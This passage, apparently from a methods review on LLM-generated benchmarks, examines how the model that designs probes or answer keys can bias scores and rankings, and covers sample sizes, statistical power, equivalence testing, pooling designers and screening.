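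In reply, Liu and colleagues compare the five families with three models from outside the filter, Grok 4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, which averaged 6.17. Claude and GPT models scored about 2.6 points higher, Qwen models scored about the same, and Gemini and DeepSeek models scored about half a point lower. Claude Sonnet 4, which took part in the filter, also scored below Claude Opus 4.1, which didn't. But like the Bias Index, these comparisons include differences in general safety, so Gemini and DeepSeek models might have scored even lower without the filter. A direct test would be to run all the targets on a sample of the 1,415 rejected questions and check whether the five families do relatively worse.

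### When the designer also writes the answer key

The strongest evidence that designers favour themselves comes from tests of knowledge and reasoning. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models generate benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, and then tested all seven on each one. They measure favouritism in two steps:

relative score = target's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of a group of reference models

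self-bias = relative score on the target's own benchmark − relative score on a human-written benchmark

Dividing the target's accuracy by the reference models' accuracy corrects for the benchmark's difficulty, and subtracting the target's relative score on the human benchmark corrects for its ability. If the target and the reference models all average 60% on the human benchmark, the target's relative score is 1.00. If it then gets 66% on its own benchmark while the reference models still average 60%, its relative score is 1.10 and its self-bias is 0.10.

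The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The figures for individual models are less reliable, because some models had probably seen the human benchmarks in training, which would raise their relative scores on the human test and make their self-bias look too low. This doesn't affect the averages, because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any benchmark, including the human one, must average exactly 1. The models therefore scored on average about 10% above the group average on their own mathematics tests, regardless of which had seen the human benchmarks.

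To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues let each model supply only one part of a benchmark at a time. They isolated the wording by having the model paraphrase human questions. They isolated the choice of questions by having OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reword the model's questions and write new answers. They isolated the answer key by using the model's answers to human questions as the key.

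| What the tested model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wording only | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions only | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key only | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The separate effects add up to more than the total effect, so they must overlap, but the answer key clearly has the largest effect. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and its wrong answer then matches the key and counts as correct.

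Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over a group of models, writing the answer key can't lower a model's expected accuracy. For example, suppose a question has two tempting answers, and model 1 picks the first with probability 0.8 and model 2 with probability 0.2. If model 1 writes the key and later takes the test, its test answer matches its key with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Model 2's answer matches that key with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Model 1 therefore has the higher expected score, even if its usual answer is wrong.

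Their remedy, SILENCER, uses several designers to correct one another:

1. Each designer merges the topic lists of all the designers and writes its questions from the merged list.
2. A randomly chosen designer paraphrases each question.
3. All the designers answer each question, and the original designer reviews their answers and revises its key.
4. The method pools the benchmarks. It gives more weight to those whose scores correlate well with the pooled scores, recalculates the pooled scores with the new weights, and repeats until the weights settle.

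Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method uses about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement comes from pooling. In mathematics, the changes to topics, wording and keys together reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Simple pooling then reduced it to 0.022, and the weights to 0.014. Pooling mainly dilutes the bias, because when five designers contribute equally, only a fifth of the questions come from any one of them. With simple pooling, the bias fell from 0.031 with three designers to 0.008 with seven. A model that contributed no questions remains at a slight disadvantage to those that did.

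Revising the answer keys alone reduced self-bias by 8% in mathematics and 27% in language understanding, which is surprisingly little if the keys are the main cause. One explanation is that the original designer still makes the final decision and often keeps its mistake. By o3-mini's assessment, the share of correct keys in the mathematics benchmarks rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Letting an independent model or a person decide might work better.

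The weights also rest on the assumption that a designer whose results disagree with the others is biased, when it may instead be the only one testing a weakness that the rest have missed. Yuan and colleagues found that the weights tracked measured self-bias well in their experiments, but they had a human benchmark for comparison, which behavioural tests often lack.

### What might reconcile the results

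Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the designer also wrote the answer key. In the role-playing study, the rules fixed the correct decision and experienced players reviewed every scenario. In *JMedEthicBench*, one of the four designers, DeepSeek-R1, also helped to score the replies, but no model from the three families in the own-family comparison did. A designer that neither writes the key nor scores the replies can affect results only through the wording and choice of questions, which had small effects in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. A behavioural benchmark could still reproduce the larger effect if the designer also wrote the standard of good behaviour for each probe or judged the replies.

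Filtering can offset the answer key's influence. In ATAD, one model (the "teacher") writes a question, another (the "student") tries to solve it, and a third (the "orchestrator") checks that it is fair. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version, and this normally continues until the student fails. In the main experiments, the same model played all three roles. Writing the answer keys should help that model, but the process normally stopped at questions it had failed, which should hurt it.

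Another ATAD experiment used three different models, and its results fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the student and GPT-4o was the checker. Compared with its average on the four original benchmarks, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 4.4 points and dropped from first to third among the seven targets reported. The other six lost 0.6 points on average, and GPT-4o gained 1.6. Yoa and colleagues describe the order as broadly preserved, which is fair for most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures were used to select the questions, fell the most. This is only one benchmark, so the result could be due to chance.

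The studies also differ in how closely they match designer and target. Yuan and colleagues tested each model on its own questions, while *JMedEthicBench* tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 on conversations written by a different Claude model, 3.7. Two models from one developer may not make the same mistakes. In the ablation by Shin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash did clearly better on its own stories, but Flash-Lite, from the same family, hardly did. In ATAD, by contrast, the small LLaMA model had a large advantage and the LLaMA designer had none. A family average hides both patterns, so the designer's own score is worth reporting separately from those of its relatives.

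## How many probes the checks need, and what scale validation adds

A handful of probes could account for some of the own-family results, such as the GPT models' slight excess of failures in the role-playing study. The number of probes also matters to builders who want to run a designer ablation on only part of a large benchmark, and to those considering *scale validation*, which means enlarging part of a small benchmark to see whether findings from 20 or 50 probes hold with several hundred. The same arithmetic applies in both cases because a smaller set stands in for a larger one.

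Cost often limits the size of a benchmark. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user argue with each target for up to 25 turns. Both models had to process the whole conversation again at every turn, so costs grew with length, and the budget limited the benchmark to 100 questions in each of two categories.

### Choosing the subset

The safest subset is a random one that the builder draws before seeing any results and then uses for every designer and target. A builder who redraws after unwelcome results will eventually find a subset on which the designers agree.

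*Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) used this approach to cut an estimated 200 days of testing to about seven. It drew 20 questions from each of the 14 categories in MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, and gave the same 280 to every model. It aimed to measure speed, memory and energy use, which doesn't require a precise ranking of the models. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way with 280 questions, and about 22 points with the 20 questions in a single category.

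Drawing a set number of probes from each category is *stratified sampling*. It guarantees that no category is missing, and it reduces noise if the categories differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has three equally large categories with failure rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. Stratifying prevents the sample from including too many probes from the hard category by chance, and lowers the variance of the overall rate by 43%. If the rates are 40%, 50% and 60%, the reduction is only 3%. When the categories differ in size but the builder draws the same number of probes from each, the overall rate should be an average weighted by each category's size in the full benchmark.

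Much recent work tries to predict full benchmark scores from far fewer questions. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on this. On some well-known benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set. Many of the methods use earlier models' answers to every question to select the most representative ones, then estimate a new model's full score from its answers to those. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, improved on existing methods with a standard regression technique, except when there was very little data to learn from. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) skips whole benchmarks and predicts a model's scores on them from its scores on others. Its predictions preserved 92.1% of the pairwise orderings of models, allowing a five-point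 margin.

These methods are of limited use for a designer ablation. They learn from earlier models' answers, and no earlier model has answered the new designer's probes. They also predict the score on the original designer's full set, including any slant in it, so even a perfect prediction would not show how models score on another designer's probes. Ling and colleagues found no proportion of questions that is safe to remove from every benchmark. They warn that a subset can preserve the overall ranking and still distort the gaps between models or reverse the order of models with close scores. They also note that plain random sampling can remain competitive with more complicated selection, so a stratified random draw is a reasonable default for an ablation.

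### How large a difference a subset can detect

The noise in a failure rate shrinks as the number of probes grows, and is greatest when the rate is near 50%. For two separate sets of 51 probes with rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/51 + 0.25/51), or about 9.9 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 19 points either way. If a target fails 40% of one designer's probes and 55% of another's, the gap is therefore not clear evidence that the designers differ.

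A check needs more probes than this margin alone would require, because half of all experiments will miss a true difference that exactly equals the margin. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning four experiments in five would detect the difference, which requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. The table applies both figures to two unpaired sets with failure rates near 50%.

| Probes in each set | 95% margin on the difference | Difference detected with 80% power |
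|---|---|---|
| 51 | 19 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 390 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 3.5 points | 5 points |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many probes. Small ablations can therefore detect large effects, such as the 33-point average drop that Li and colleagues found on invented facts with 50 items, but they provide little evidence about differences of five or ten points.

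An ablation in *SPINE* shows both cases. The simulated user believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and pressed the target to agree. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5 as the simulated user, the share of conversations in which DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in within 25 turns fell from 92% to 75%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on that 17-point drop is about 10 points, so the drop is probably real. Within the first five turns, the share fell only from 50% to 46%, with a margin of about 14 points, which is too uncertain to show whether the designer matters in short conversations. Tang and colleagues tested only one target, so the ablation measures the designer's effect on how often that target gives in, but not on how models rank.

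Pairing, or giving two targets the same probes, can reduce the number of probes needed. Both targets tend to fail the hard probes, so the difference between them varies less than it would with separate sets. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the required number halves. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15. That factor would reduce 390 probes to about 180.

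In a designer ablation, the same target also answers two designers' versions of each item. Pairing the results by item saves more probes when the two versions have more in common. The results may be closely correlated if the new designer only rewrites a flawed answer to the same question, but the correlation may be near zero if it invents a new scenario from the same general instructions.

Software can make pairing look more helpful than it is. To detect a difference between 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, a builder needs 1,028 paired probes. Kotawala showed that applying the usual correction for pairing to the output of three of five common formulas and calculators gives 515 instead.

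A claim about rankings needs more probes than a claim about levels, because a designer-target interaction combines the noise of four failure rates instead of two. Without pairing, detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 785 probes per set. If the two targets' results on the same probes correlate at 0.5, the number falls back to about 390.

### Several probes from one item

These calculations treat every probe as independent. Many benchmarks instead write several probes around one scenario, with different wordings or kinds of pressure, and a target that fails one of them is likely to fail the others. The effective number of probes is roughly:

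total probes ÷ (1 + (probes per item − 1) × correlation between probes from the same item)

With 50 scenarios, four probes each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 probes carry as much information as 80 independent ones (200 ÷ 2.5). A more general method is to resample whole items, as Długosz and colleagues did with mathematics questions. The builder draws 50 scenarios at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, takes all the probes for each, recalculates the result, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error without the builder having to estimate the correlation.

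The correction can alter conclusions even on large tests. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro and found that four of the nine gaps between adjacently ranked models were too small to detect with 80% power, even using all 12,032 questions. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number to six.

Adaptive conversations have the same problem at the level of turns. Tang and colleagues found that targets weakened their position after 44.3% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% to 26% for other kinds of argument. The 15,771 turns behind these figures come from only 1,200 conversations about 200 questions. The gap is large enough that it would probably remain if whole questions were resampled. It is less certain to remain with a different designer, because the same model wrote all the appeals and decided when to use them.

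### Agreement between rankings

With few targets, a high rank correlation can easily arise by chance because there are few possible orders. Three targets can be ordered in 6 ways, so two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in six. Five targets can be ordered in 120 ways, and only 5 of those (about 4%) give a Spearman correlation of 0.9 or more, namely the identical order and the four that swap two neighbours. An ablation with three targets therefore can't provide much evidence that a ranking is stable, however many probes it uses.

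Noise can also make a stable ranking look unstable. Suppose five targets have true failure rates of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%, whoever writes the probes. With 51 probes, and if the targets' results are uncorrelated, two neighbouring targets come out in the wrong order about 30% of the time. Two designers would agree on the order of a given neighbouring pair only about 58% of the time. With 390 probes, the chance of a wrong order falls to about 8%.

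Rank correlations tend to have wide interval estimates. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes in companies, compared 12 models' ranking on the benchmark with their ranking on real changes. The correlation was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92. The interval was calculated by resampling the real changes, keeping trials from the same study together, and doesn't include the uncertainty in the benchmark scores. Five models had nearly equal scores on the real changes, so small differences could reorder them.

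Rankings look more stable when a subset of questions is compared with the full test than when it is compared with a new set. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly drew part of its 899 questions, stratified by discipline, and compared the order of the top ten models with their order on the full set. Kendall's tau averaged 0.89 with half of the questions and 0.97 with 90% of them. But the full set contains every question in the subset, and this overlap forces some agreement. For a score near 50%, a random half of the questions typically differs from the full set by about 1.7 points, while a new set the size of that half would differ by about 2.9. High agreement therefore shows that the subset is a good substitute for the full benchmark, but not that a new set of probes, from the same designer or another, would give the same ranking.

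### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Builders who run an ablation usually hope to find no difference, and a small ablation makes that result likely. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". If a designer's probes raised failure rates from 45% to 60%, a comparison of two sets of 51 probes would miss the difference about two times in three.

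To support a claim that two designers give the same result, a builder needs an *equivalence test*. The builder first states a margin, the largest difference too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), which the designers pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof, since a small or noisy experiment now fails instead of passing.

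If two designers' probes have the same true failure rate, near 50%, showing with 80% power that the rates agree within 10 points takes about 430 unpaired probes per designer. Showing agreement within 5 points takes about 1,700 per designer. With 51 per designer, even identical observed rates would rule out only differences of more than about 16 points.

The margin determines what a pass means, and researchers justify it in different ways. The translation paper allowed 3 points on a 100-point scale because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of scores and less than the usual disagreement between human annotators. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allowed 5 percentage points because the groups of models it was meant to distinguish differed by 30 to 48, and it repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean,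 allowed 10 points, the same tolerance it had used to set difficulty levels. All 12 models that scored above the bottom of the scale passed, including four with statistically significant differences between the languages of up to 4.8 points, which count as too small to matter under a 10-point margin.

For a designer ablation, the margin should come from the claim the builder wants to defend. If a target fails 28% of the probes and the limit for release is 35%, another designer could raise the failure rate by up to 7 points without changing the decision, so the margin for that rate is at most 7 points. If target X beats target Y by 12 points, the margin applies to the change in that gap. Any change under 12 points preserves the order, though a cautious builder might choose a margin of 6. *NOLLI*'s 10-point margin would be far too wide for a leaderboard where neighbouring models are 3 points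 apart. To show that a 3-point lead survives a change of designer, a builder would need roughly 9,500 probes per set without pairing, so reporting a tie would be more sensible.

Some researchers report the smallest equivalence margin their data support instead of fixing one in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this to avoid choosing a convenient threshold. This is informative, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that it only rules out larger effects and doesn't establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand what size of effect would matter. In one of that paper's replications, the estimated effect was close to zero (−0.08 standard deviations), but the data could rule out only effects larger than 0.43, and the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

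### A designer swap on 51 scenarios

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) includes a check that shows how these rules work on real data. The paper presents a safety benchmark for models that keep following a safety rule after the situation has made it harmful. In one example, a model that should normally leave files alone learns that a running process is encrypting a whole file server, which makes waiting the dangerous choice. Choi and Kwon took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from an existing benchmark, PacifAIst, and had Gemini 3 Flash write a short "situational update" for each that changed which answer was right. A target model's score is the percentage of its initially correct answers that it keeps after the update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-highest score of the 12 models, 43.8%, well above the other three leading commercial models.

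To check whether this depended on the designer, Choi and Kwon drew 51 dilemmas, 17 from each of the three categories, and had GPT-5.4 mini write new updates. They kept the dilemmas, instructions and validation rules the same and retested four targets. Each target had answered 44 or 45 of the original dilemmas correctly, so the percentages are based on small counts.

| Target | Gemini 3 Flash's updates | GPT-5.4 mini's updates | Change |
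|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% (23 of 44) | 50.0% (22 of 44) | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% (10 of 44) | 25.0% (11 of 44) | +2.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.8% (8 of 45) | 24.4% (11 of 45) | +6.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% (7 of 45) | 26.7% (12 of 45) | +11.1 |

The main claim holds up well. Claude has the highest rate with both designers and leads the next target by 30 points with one and 23 with the other. Even the smaller lead is more than twice its standard error.

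Only Claude's place at the top is the same in both versions, although Choi and Kwon also write that the relative order of the four targets is preserved. Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from the lowest rate to the second highest, and the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.4. Of the 24 possible orders of four targets, 9 would match at least that well. These results don't show that the designer changed the order, because the three lower targets failed 11, 11 and 12 times with GPT-5.4 mini's updates, and a single different answer could rearrange them.

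Gemini's failure rate rose by 11 points, or five more failures, when a model from another family wrote the updates. Choi and Kwon describe this as a mild trend consistent with an own-family effect, and suggest that the main results may slightly understate Gemini's brittleness. The published rates don't show which dilemmas changed. The evidence for a real effect would be strongest if all seven original failures remained and five new ones appeared, but even then an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.06. If any of the original failures became passes, the evidence would be even weaker.

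The own-family explanation doesn't fully fit the other targets. GPT-5.4 failed slightly more often even though its new designer was from its own family. Grok's failure rate rose by 6.6 points although it is unrelated to both designers, so part of Gemini's increase may be due to GPT-5.4 mini writing harder updates. Correcting for this with the interaction from the previous section gives 11.1 − 2.3 = 8.8 points for the Gemini and GPT families together. If the two versions were unpaired, the margin of error would be about 24 points either way.

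Choi and Kwon note that each target's confidence intervals overlap and that no single change is significant. They don't conclude that the designers are equivalent, and they call the experiment a robustness check that cannot isolate designer effects. They are right to be cautious, because an unpaired equivalence test on these numbers would rule out only changes of about 20 points or more for Claude, the target with the steadiest rate, and about 25 or more for Gemini.

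A larger check was feasible. Detecting a change from 15.6% to 26.7% with 80% power takes about 210 usable dilemmas per version, even without pairing, and about 300 of the benchmark's 351 are usable for Gemini. Each dilemma needs only a short update and one multiple-choice answer from each target, so rewriting all 351 would have taken far less work than a second set of long conversations. It would probably have settled whether the 11-point difference was real.

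Choi and Kwon also avoided a false conclusion by comparing both designers on the same 51 dilemmas. If they had compared Claude's 50.0% on the new updates with its published 43.8% on all 351 dilemmas, Claude would have appeared to do worse with the new designer instead of slightly better.

### Enlarging a small test

Scale validation addresses a different risk, that a finding is due to chance in a small sample. The builder chooses some of the benchmark's categories, either at random or because an important claim depends on them, and has the same designer write many more probes for each, using the same instructions. The builder should then run the new probes on every target and analyse the results separately from the old ones.

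Suppose a benchmark has 20 probes for each of eight kinds of pressure, and the most effective kind succeeds 56% of the time, against an average of 40%. Even if all eight kinds had a true success rate of 40%, the highest observed rate would still average about 56% by chance. With 200 new probes for each kind, the highest rate would typically be only 45%, so a kind that stayed near 56% would almost certainly be more effective than average.

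It matters to score the new probes separately because the old results include the luck that the check is meant to detect. If the best category's 20 old probes succeeded 56% of the time and 20 new ones succeeded 40% of the time, the combined rate would be 48%. A builder who looked only at the combined rate might conclude that the finding had weakened but survived.

Published benchmarks seldom report such a check, and those that add prompts usually do so for another reason. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) expanded a pilot of 30 starting prompts to 45 to cover more kinds of task. Its system rewrites each prompt until the target fails and a panel of judges confirms the failure, and it succeeded with all 45. The larger set gives slightly more confidence that the method nearly always works, raising the lower 95% limit on its success rate from about 90% to about 94%. But 30 of the 45 prompts come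 from the pilot, and because the method succeeded every time, there are no differences between categories to confirm or overturn.

The growth curve in *CART* is closer to a scale validation. Zhang and colleagues took the seven runs with GPT-5.5 as the designer and Kimi K2.6 as the target, one for each judge, and plotted the cumulative failure rate after every 15 cases, from 15 to 285. The rates moved substantially at first, as expected when one case out of 15 is worth almost 7 points. Over the last five checkpoints, from 225 to 285 cases, no run's rate varied by more than 1.5 points. The average of the seven was 57.73% at 225 cases and 57.83% at 285. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the estimates had stabilised and that short runs can mislead.

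The second conclusion is sound, but the flat curves are weaker evidence of stability than they look, because a cumulative rate tends to move less as cases accumulate. Of the 285 cases behind the later rate, 79% were already included in the rate at 225. Even if every case were an independent coin toss, the rate would typically move by only about 1.5 points between those checkpoints.

The failure rate among the new cases alone is more informative. The published averages imply a rate of about 58.2% for the last 60 cases in each run, close to the 57.7% for the first 225. On average, the adaptive designer seems neither to have become steadily better at finding failures nor to have run out of ideas at this late stage. This is evidence that 285 cases were enough for these runs, but hundreds more of GPT-5.5's probes would not have shown how much lower the rates were with the other six designers.

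### Why more probes cannot replace more designers

The reliability formula for crossed designs shows how the two kinds of effort compare. Its noise term here is the variance that each probe adds, divided by the total number of probes. Suppose, as before, that the target variance is 100 and the interaction variance is 25, and that each probe adds a variance of 2,000. A pass-or-fail probe that targets fail 28% of the time adds about that much, since 0.28 × 0.72 is about 0.20, or 2,000 in squared percentage points. This figure is somewhat too high when all targets answer the same probes, because differences in difficulty that affect every target equally cancel out.

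With one designer and 200 probes, reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 25 + 10) = 0.74. The table also shows other ways to allocate the effort and gives the 95% margin for comparing two targets.

| Designers | Probes from each | Total probes | Reliability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.74 | 16 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.79 | 14 points |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.82 | 13 points |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.86 | 11 points |

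Ten times as many probes from the same designer raise reliability by only 0.05, because the interaction term stays at 25. Splitting the original 200 probes between four designers raises it by 0.12 without adding conversations. Four designers with about 25 probes each would match the reliability of 2,000 probes from a single designer.

Anand measured a similar trade-off between judges and questions. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions for chatbots, a single judge needed 153 questions to match the reliability of two judges on 30 questions. On MT-Bench with its own scoring instructions, a single judge needed 77 questions to match two judges on 30 at a reliability of 0.75, and could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for designers across several benchmarks, so the right value for the interaction variance is unknown.

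The advice changes if interactions are small. With an interaction variance of 4 instead of 25, one designer with 2,000 probes has a reliability of 0.95, and four designers with 50 each have 0.90. Adding probes would then be better than adding designers, particularly if each new designer needs weeks of adjustment to its instructions. But a benchmark's builder needs at least two designers to estimate the interaction variance and tell which case applies, however many probes each designer writes.

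## Making a benchmark less dependent on one designer

Builders who have probes from two or more designers can use them both to measure a benchmark's dependence on any one designer and to reduce it. Builders can also limit a designer's choices, screen its probes, or adjust the scores afterwards.

### Pooling several designers

In a pooled benchmark, several designers write equal shares of the probes and every target answers all of them. A designer that happens to be hard on one target affects only part of that target's score, which is why splitting 200 probes among four designers raised reliability in the previous section's example. Pooling doesn't remove habits that all the designers share, such as an idea of what a safety test looks like. It doesn't require more conversations, but the builder has to get the instructions working for every designer and check each one's output.

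*DevBench* (2026), a test of code completion, pooled tasks from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each designer wrote 684 candidates from the same instructions, and about 600 from each survived the checks. Nine newer models ranked in nearly the same order on each designer's tasks, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.91. A regression that allowed for differences between targets, designers, programming languages and kinds of task found no significant own-family effect. However, the targets' scores ranged from 18% to 43.5%, and a spread that wide makes a ranking easier to reproduce. The designers also had less freedom than usual, because the kinds of task came from records of real programmers' work.

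*PolicyLLM* (2026), which tests understanding of government policy, reports much less agreement. It ranked seven models on questions pooled from three designers, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.34 with the one from GPT-4o's questions alone. The paper concludes that single-source benchmarks are fundamentally biased. But most of the disagreement comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from second place to last, and without it the correlation is 0.84. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 69% on Claude's questions and 49% on GPT-4o's, but 85% on a set with questions from both designers. An average of the first two scores can't exceed 69%, so either the sets contained different questions or the table has errors.

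Even when designers contribute equal numbers of probes, those whose probes produce larger gaps between targets have more influence on the ranking. Suppose target X fails 1% of designer A's probes and 30% of designer B's, while target Y fails 3% and 20%. Their pooled failure rates are 15.5% and 11.5%, so Y ranks higher because the gap on B's probes is larger. The builder could standardise each designer's scores before pooling them, but that would magnify the noise in A's small gap. Equal weights, with each designer's results published alongside the total, are easier to defend than standardised scores or SILENCER's weights.

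### Leaving out the target's own family

A pooled score can still be affected by probes and judgments from the target model's own family. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) distinguishes the bias of a model that writes the test from the bias of a model that grades it, and warns that the two may compound when one model does both. To remove both biases from a target's score, the builder has to leave out the probes and judgments that come from the target's family. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), where models assess one another, excludes the grades that models give themselves, but that rule alone would still let a target benefit from questions it had written.

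Leaving out probes by related designers means that targets from different families are tested on different probes, which can distort the ranking. If three designers' probes have failure rates of 20%, 30% and 40% for every target, a target related to the first designer fails 35% of the time and one related to the third fails 25%. The builder can correct for this by comparing each target's score with the average of unrelated targets on the same probes, or by comparing two targets only on probes from designers unrelated to either. With three designers from different families, the second method may leave only one designer's probes for each comparison.

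The method also discards evidence. If a designer is unusually good at finding a weakness that models in its own family really have, those models' scores will no longer show it. Reporting each target's score with and without its own family's probes helps readers check whether the ranking depends on the own-family effect.

### Templates and fixed answers

Pooling averages over the designers' choices, while templates reduce the number of choices a designer can make. *SOMA*, the benchmark on human movement in first-person video, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to fill in question templates. People had already annotated the videos with timed descriptions of each action. Gemini picks a suitable stretch of these annotations and uses it to complete a template, such as one asking what the person does after opening the refrigerator for the second time. The annotations also supply the correct answer. For this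 kind of question, at least two of the three wrong options must be things the person did after opening the refrigerator on other occasions.

Because of this, most errors in the answer key don't come from Gemini, which matters because the key was the main source of self-bias in experiments by Yuan and colleagues. Gemini still selects the stretch of video and the occasion to ask about, and it may generate one of the wrong options. The templates also didn't guarantee good questions. Of the 2,127 questions that reached human review, reviewers accepted 945, edited 586 and deleted 596.

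Using templates shifts part of the dependence from the model to the person who wrote the template. A bigger problem is that templates reduce variety. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests of social bias lack diversity, and that fixed answers can't capture realistic conversations. This matters less for a question about which hand someone used than for a test of sycophancy, which may appear only after the user has argued for several turns.

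### Screening with several models

Screening with several models reduces the disadvantage to any one of them. In the earlier example, a model that failed 20% of the candidates failed 100% of the probes it had screened. If four such models screen the probes and the builder keeps any that at least one of them fails, each screening model's failure rate rises only to 34%, assuming their failures are unrelated. The disadvantage falls from 80 points to 14. Screening with models that won't be among the targets removes it, except where the targets include related models that share their weaknesses.

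*SOMA* screened out questions that models could answer without the video. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, guessed from the text alone, and the pipeline removed any question that at least two of them got right. This eliminated 45.9% of the 3,928 candidates. Many of these questions may have been sound, since four models choosing at random among four options would lead to the removal of 26% of questions.

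*SOMA* presents Gemini's role in screening the questions as a protection against favouring Gemini, but it could put Gemini at a disadvantage. If all four screening models had guessed at random, Gemini's guesses would be right on only 14% of the surviving questions, rather than 25%. Gemini would therefore score below chance on questions where it couldn't make out the video and repeated its earlier guess. Of the 37 models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash had also screened the questions. It scored 34.8%, against 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference in ability could explain that gap, and repeating the filter without Gemini would show whether screening contributed.

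Screening also changes what the score measures. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test on the Chinese fortune-telling system Bazi, all six models answered the same 45% of the questions correctly, and none answered another 8% correctly. If a builder removed the questions that every model got right, a model with 70% on the full set would score 46% on the rest. The paper warns that selecting questions by models' results can alter the range of difficulty.

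### Matching difficulty across designers

Designers are hard to compare when their probes differ greatly in difficulty, as in the role-playing study. Matching the difficulty would help, but models are unreliable at doing this.

The crudest method is to request a level of difficulty. In *AutoBench* (2025), models write tasks for one another, and the instructions specify "a very difficult" task 60% of the time and "a difficult" one 30% of the time. Two designers may understand those words differently. Having a model rate the finished probes isn't much better. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had GPT-4o label 1,825 programming problems as easy, medium or hard. Its labels matched the official ones 37.75% of the time and leaned towards easier ratings, while a simple statistical model trained on features of the problems matched 86%.

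Ratings also depend on the rater. In *SPM-Bench* (2026), a microscopy test, four models rated the quality of the same 200 questions. Their average scores for scientific accuracy ranged from 3.98 out of 5 (GPT-5.5) to 4.90 (Qwen 3.6 Max), so a cut-off at 4 would be much stricter with GPT-5.5 as the rater.

These weaknesses help explain the result in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, where the two designers' errors got similar subtlety ratings but very different scores. Across the original 2,092 items, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.115 between an error's subtlety rating and the targets' accuracy. They say that subtlety predicts difficulty, which is true statistically, but a correlation that small accounts for about 1% of the variation in ranks. The correlation may be small partly because their filter had sent back most errors rated below 4, leaving little variation in the ratings.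 That makes it a poor measure of how well GPT-4o judges subtlety in general, but a builder who filters the same way will face the same problem.

A model's answers predict how difficult a question is somewhat better than its own judgments of difficulty do. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) found that the probability a model gave to the correct answer had correlations of up to about 0.33 and 0.39 with the measured difficulty of questions from two medical exams. Human ratings also predict only moderately well which problems are hard for models. In *RIDE* (2025), the correlation between human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and models' average accuracy on them was about −0.52.

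The better method is to run the probes on reference models that aren't among the targets, and choose sets with similar failure rates. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, refines this by estimating each probe's difficulty and each model's ability together. But two sets with the same average difficulty can still test different weaknesses. The builder may also have to discard the strongest designer's hardest probes, which could be the most valuable in a safety test, so matching difficulty makes more sense in an experiment about designers than in the final benchmark.

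### Human-written and naturally occurring prompts

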